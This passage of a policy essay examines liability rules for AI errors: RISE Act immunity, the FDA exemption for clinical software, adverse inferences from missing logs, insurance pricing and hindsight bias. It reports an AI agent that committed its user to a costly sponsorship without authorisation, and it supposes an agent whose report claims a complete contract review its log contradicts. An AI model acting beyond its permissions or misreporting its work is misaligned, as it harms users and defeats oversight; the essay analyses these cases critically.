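The definition of "error" is odd as well. It covers a false output if a reasonable developer could foresee that it would cause harm, or a failure at a task the product is claimed to perform. Read literally, the bill makes immunity more certain for foreseeable harm than for unforeseeable harm. A simple amendment would improve the bill considerably by limiting immunity to errors that a competent professional could have found, at reasonable cost, by using what the developer disclosed.

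The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, listed no cosponsors in April 2026, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still showed the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee in June. It was to take effect on 1 December 2025, a year ago. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse when the current Congress ends.

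### An exemption for software that doctors can review

American medical device law already rewards developers for making software reviewable, although the reward is less regulation and not less liability. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, excluded some decision software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

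1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables her to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data they relied on and how well it performed in clinical studies, including for different groups of patients. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or corrupted data. One of the agency's examples is a program that searches a database of clinical studies to rank cancer drugs. The doctor gets the full study reports, with a short summary of how strong each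 study is, and has time to read them.

People rely more on automated suggestions when they have to act quickly, so the FDA still regulates software for critical, time-sensitive decisions. It does not intend to regulate a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but a version that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours remains a regulated device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has still not defined "time-critical".

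Avoiding device regulation is a substantial reward because it saves a developer time and money. But it isn't available where errors are hardest to detect. The skin-cancer app and the hospital's cancer test both analyse images, so neither could qualify, however clear its explanations were. The app would also fail because it advises patients rather than professionals.

Developers could also meet the fourth criterion without helping anyone catch errors. The criterion concerns what the software is intended to enable, and the FDA suggests usability testing only "in some cases". In the experiments described earlier, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong answers more. A trial in which doctors use the software on cases with planted errors would be better evidence that they can review its advice, though it would cost more than writing an explanation.

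The exemption doesn't prevent an injured patient from suing, but it might affect how a court divides the blame. A developer that claimed the exemption has in effect represented that doctors can check its software, and it may use the same claim to argue that the doctor should have caught the error. A court should want evidence that doctors can catch such errors.

### Missing records

Records matter most when nobody is watching the agent work. Yao recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He couldn't afford it and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

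To decide who is responsible, a court would need to know whether Heyneman had authorised the agent to spend money and whether it had asked him before agreeing. Yao proposes using the agent's log as the main evidence. The court would check whether:

- the user had set a goal
- the logged steps connected that goal to the harmful one
- the harmful step fell within the agent's permissions
- the agent took a high-risk step, such as a large payment, without asking for confirmation

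The developer or deployer that controls the logging would have to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. If records were missing or selective, the court could assume that the missing information would have hurt the case of the party that should have kept it (an adverse inference). It could also make that party prove that it was not responsible. The PLD already does something similar when a company withholds evidence. California's AB 316, which Yao also describes, prevents defendants from escaping liability just by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

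This rule would reward developers who keep complete logs, since a log can also show that the user approved the step that went wrong. The rule is particularly useful for undetectable errors because it doesn't require the user to have noticed anything at the time.

A log can't prevent harm if nobody reads it until afterward. Suppose an agent's log shows that it opened only 37 of 40 contracts, but its report describes a complete review. The developer could have caught the mismatch automatically and warned the user. Courts should treat the developer's silence as a failure to warn. Otherwise, developers will keep logs only for use in court.

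A developer could also avoid controlling any logs by releasing its model for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan (2026) notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to prove which model the attacker used if it was released this way. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can log what people do with it, so penalties for missing logs could encourage developers to release models for download instead. Full logs of medical or legal conversations also create privacy risks, so courts should penalise only the loss of records that a reasonable company would have kept.

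### Insurance

Insurers can reward safer systems through their prices, without any change in the law. Yao suggests lower premiums for AI systems that ask for confirmation, display uncertainty and keep logs, and surcharges for agents that act without limits. In March 2026, HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, announced liability insurance for small businesses that use AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, through policies that pay out if a system falls short of an agreed standard. To price such a policy, an insurer has to test the system or examine someone else's tests.

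Which improvements an insurer rewards depends on what it measures. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system 10,000 times a year, and 2% of the outputs are wrong. Staff catch half of the 200 errors, and one in 20 of the rest causes a loss of $100,000. The insurer expects to pay for five losses, or $500,000. That expected cost falls to $250,000 if the developer halves the error rate, or if better flags help staff catch 75% of errors instead of 50%. A premium based on the number of errors staff miss would reward both improvements, while one based only on the error rate would reward just the first.

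Insurance also has a weakness specific to hidden errors. An insurer saves money when a user finds an error before it does harm, but pays more when a victim finds it afterwards. If nobody learns that an AI system caused an injury, nobody files a claim. Insurers therefore have reason to favour flags and links that help users catch errors, but less reason to favour logs that help victims prove their cases.

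Other insurers prefer to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, has drafted optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion may make a business more careful, because it will have to pay for AI errors itself. But if a small law firm has no cover and few assets, its client may not be compensated. Insurers' worry about AI is understandable, because a single faulty update can cause errors at a thousand hospitals in the same week, while fires rarely damage so many at once.

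Developers and their customers can game insurance too. A developer might have its system tested on easy cases, and a hospital with generous cover might stop checking as carefully. Insurers usually respond to less careful checking by making the customer pay part of each loss.

### The devices compared

| Device | Effect on prevention | Effect on detection | Effect on compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
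| Lower liability for checkable outputs | Strong where users can't check, weaker where they can | Strong, if developers must prove that ordinary users find the errors | Good, if the reduction doesn't reduce what third parties receive |
| RISE Act immunity | Weak once the developer has disclosed enough | Some, for kinds of error that professionals can recognise | Poor, especially when no professional could have found the error |
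| FDA exemption | Possibly negative, because exempt software avoids device regulation | Some, but not for image analysis or consumer apps | Little direct effect |
| Adverse inference from missing logs | Indirect, because developers expect to lose more cases | Strong after the harm, weak before it unless developers must report gaps | Good, because victims can prove more cases |
| Insurance priced on tests | Good, if the tests resemble real use | Good for errors that users catch in time, if prices reflect them | Good for covered losses, none for excluded ones |

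Lower liability for checkable outputs seems the most promising of these rules. It would work better with a logging rule, because the log can record what the user saw and whether she opened the source.

### Users who will not check

Critics may object that links and flags mainly help developers blame users. Most users won't open every link, and developers know that. Yao concedes that people may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without thinking, and that displays of uncertainty may overwhelm users. Selbst's worry that courts may blame the nearest person applies here too.

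The objection is right about features that make errors detectable in theory but not in practice. Any reduction should therefore be based on the errors that ordinary users actually find, including users who don't click. If a link would expose an error to everyone who opened it, but only 10% of lawyers open it, the developer should get less credit than one whose tool blocks the citation until it has been matched to a real case. A lawyer can still be at fault for ignoring the link, because her profession requires her to check. A consumer usually has no such duty, so courts should rarely reduce her compensation unless the warning was specific, prominent and easy to follow.

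### Companies that would rather not know

Liability can also discourage developers from looking for errors. Ramakrishnan argues that a company that investigates its product's risks may create evidence for future plaintiffs. Its test results can help prove that the product caused an injury and that the company knew of the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have long faced the same incentive. Ramakrishnan considers it especially worrying for AI because much of the expertise needed to understand the risks is inside the companies.

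Shavell was more optimistic about strict liability in a 1992 article on the incentive to obtain information about risk. A company that pays for all the harm it causes wants to know about dangers, because knowing helps it avoid losses. The disagreement is largely about whether companies pay for all the harm.

Suppose the maker of the skin app correctly suspects that the app does badly on pale moles. The flaw caused $10 million of harm last year and will cause another $10 million next year unless the company finds and fixes it. Testing costs $1 million and the repair $3 million. Assume victims can prove 20% of their cases without the test results and 80% with them.

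| | Company doesn't test | Company tests and fixes the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays for all harm | $20 million | $14 million |
| Company pays only for harm that victims can prove | $4 million | $12 million |

Testing saves the company $6 million if it pays for all the harm, but costs it an extra $8 million if it pays only for what victims can prove, because the results help last year's victims to win. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, since victims must still prove that the app's defect caused their injuries.

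Ramakrishnan suggests making developers pay extra damages if they lose a case and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. In this example, damages for a company that didn't test would have to more than triple before testing became the cheaper choice. Ramakrishnan also suggests extra damages for developers that did not hire competent, independent investigators, but doubts that such changes would be enough for the most advanced AI. For those systems, Ramakrishnan wants the law to require investigation in advance, with outsiders checking that it happens.

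The RISE Act starts its 30-day deadline when the developer "discovers" a failure, so a developer that stops looking for failures has fewer deadlines to meet. Adverse inferences have the opposite effect, because a company can't benefit from failing to keep records. Credit for checkable outputs would also encourage research, since a developer could earn it only by testing which errors users find.

### Judging in hindsight

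By the time of a trial, everybody knows which answer was wrong, and that knowledge can strongly affect how people judge fault. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood, and 24% thought it should. They told others that the flood had already happened, and 57% judged the city negligent for not taking the same precaution. A jury that has just heard an expert explain an AI error may similarly overestimate how easy it was to spot.

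A court can reduce this problem by recreating the user's position. An expert could give 50 lawyers 40 AI outputs, including the disputed one, without hinting that it is wrong. If 35 of them catch the error in the time they would normally have, the user was probably careless, but if only five do, it would be unfair to blame her. The test may overstate how often users would notice the error, because people who know they are in an experiment tend to pay more attention.

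Such an experiment would cost too much for most claims. In smaller cases, courts could use published detection rates for the same kind of error or the developer's own user tests. They could also check the log for the sources and warnings that were on the screen when the user made her decision, rather than rely on what an expert found after weeks of looking.
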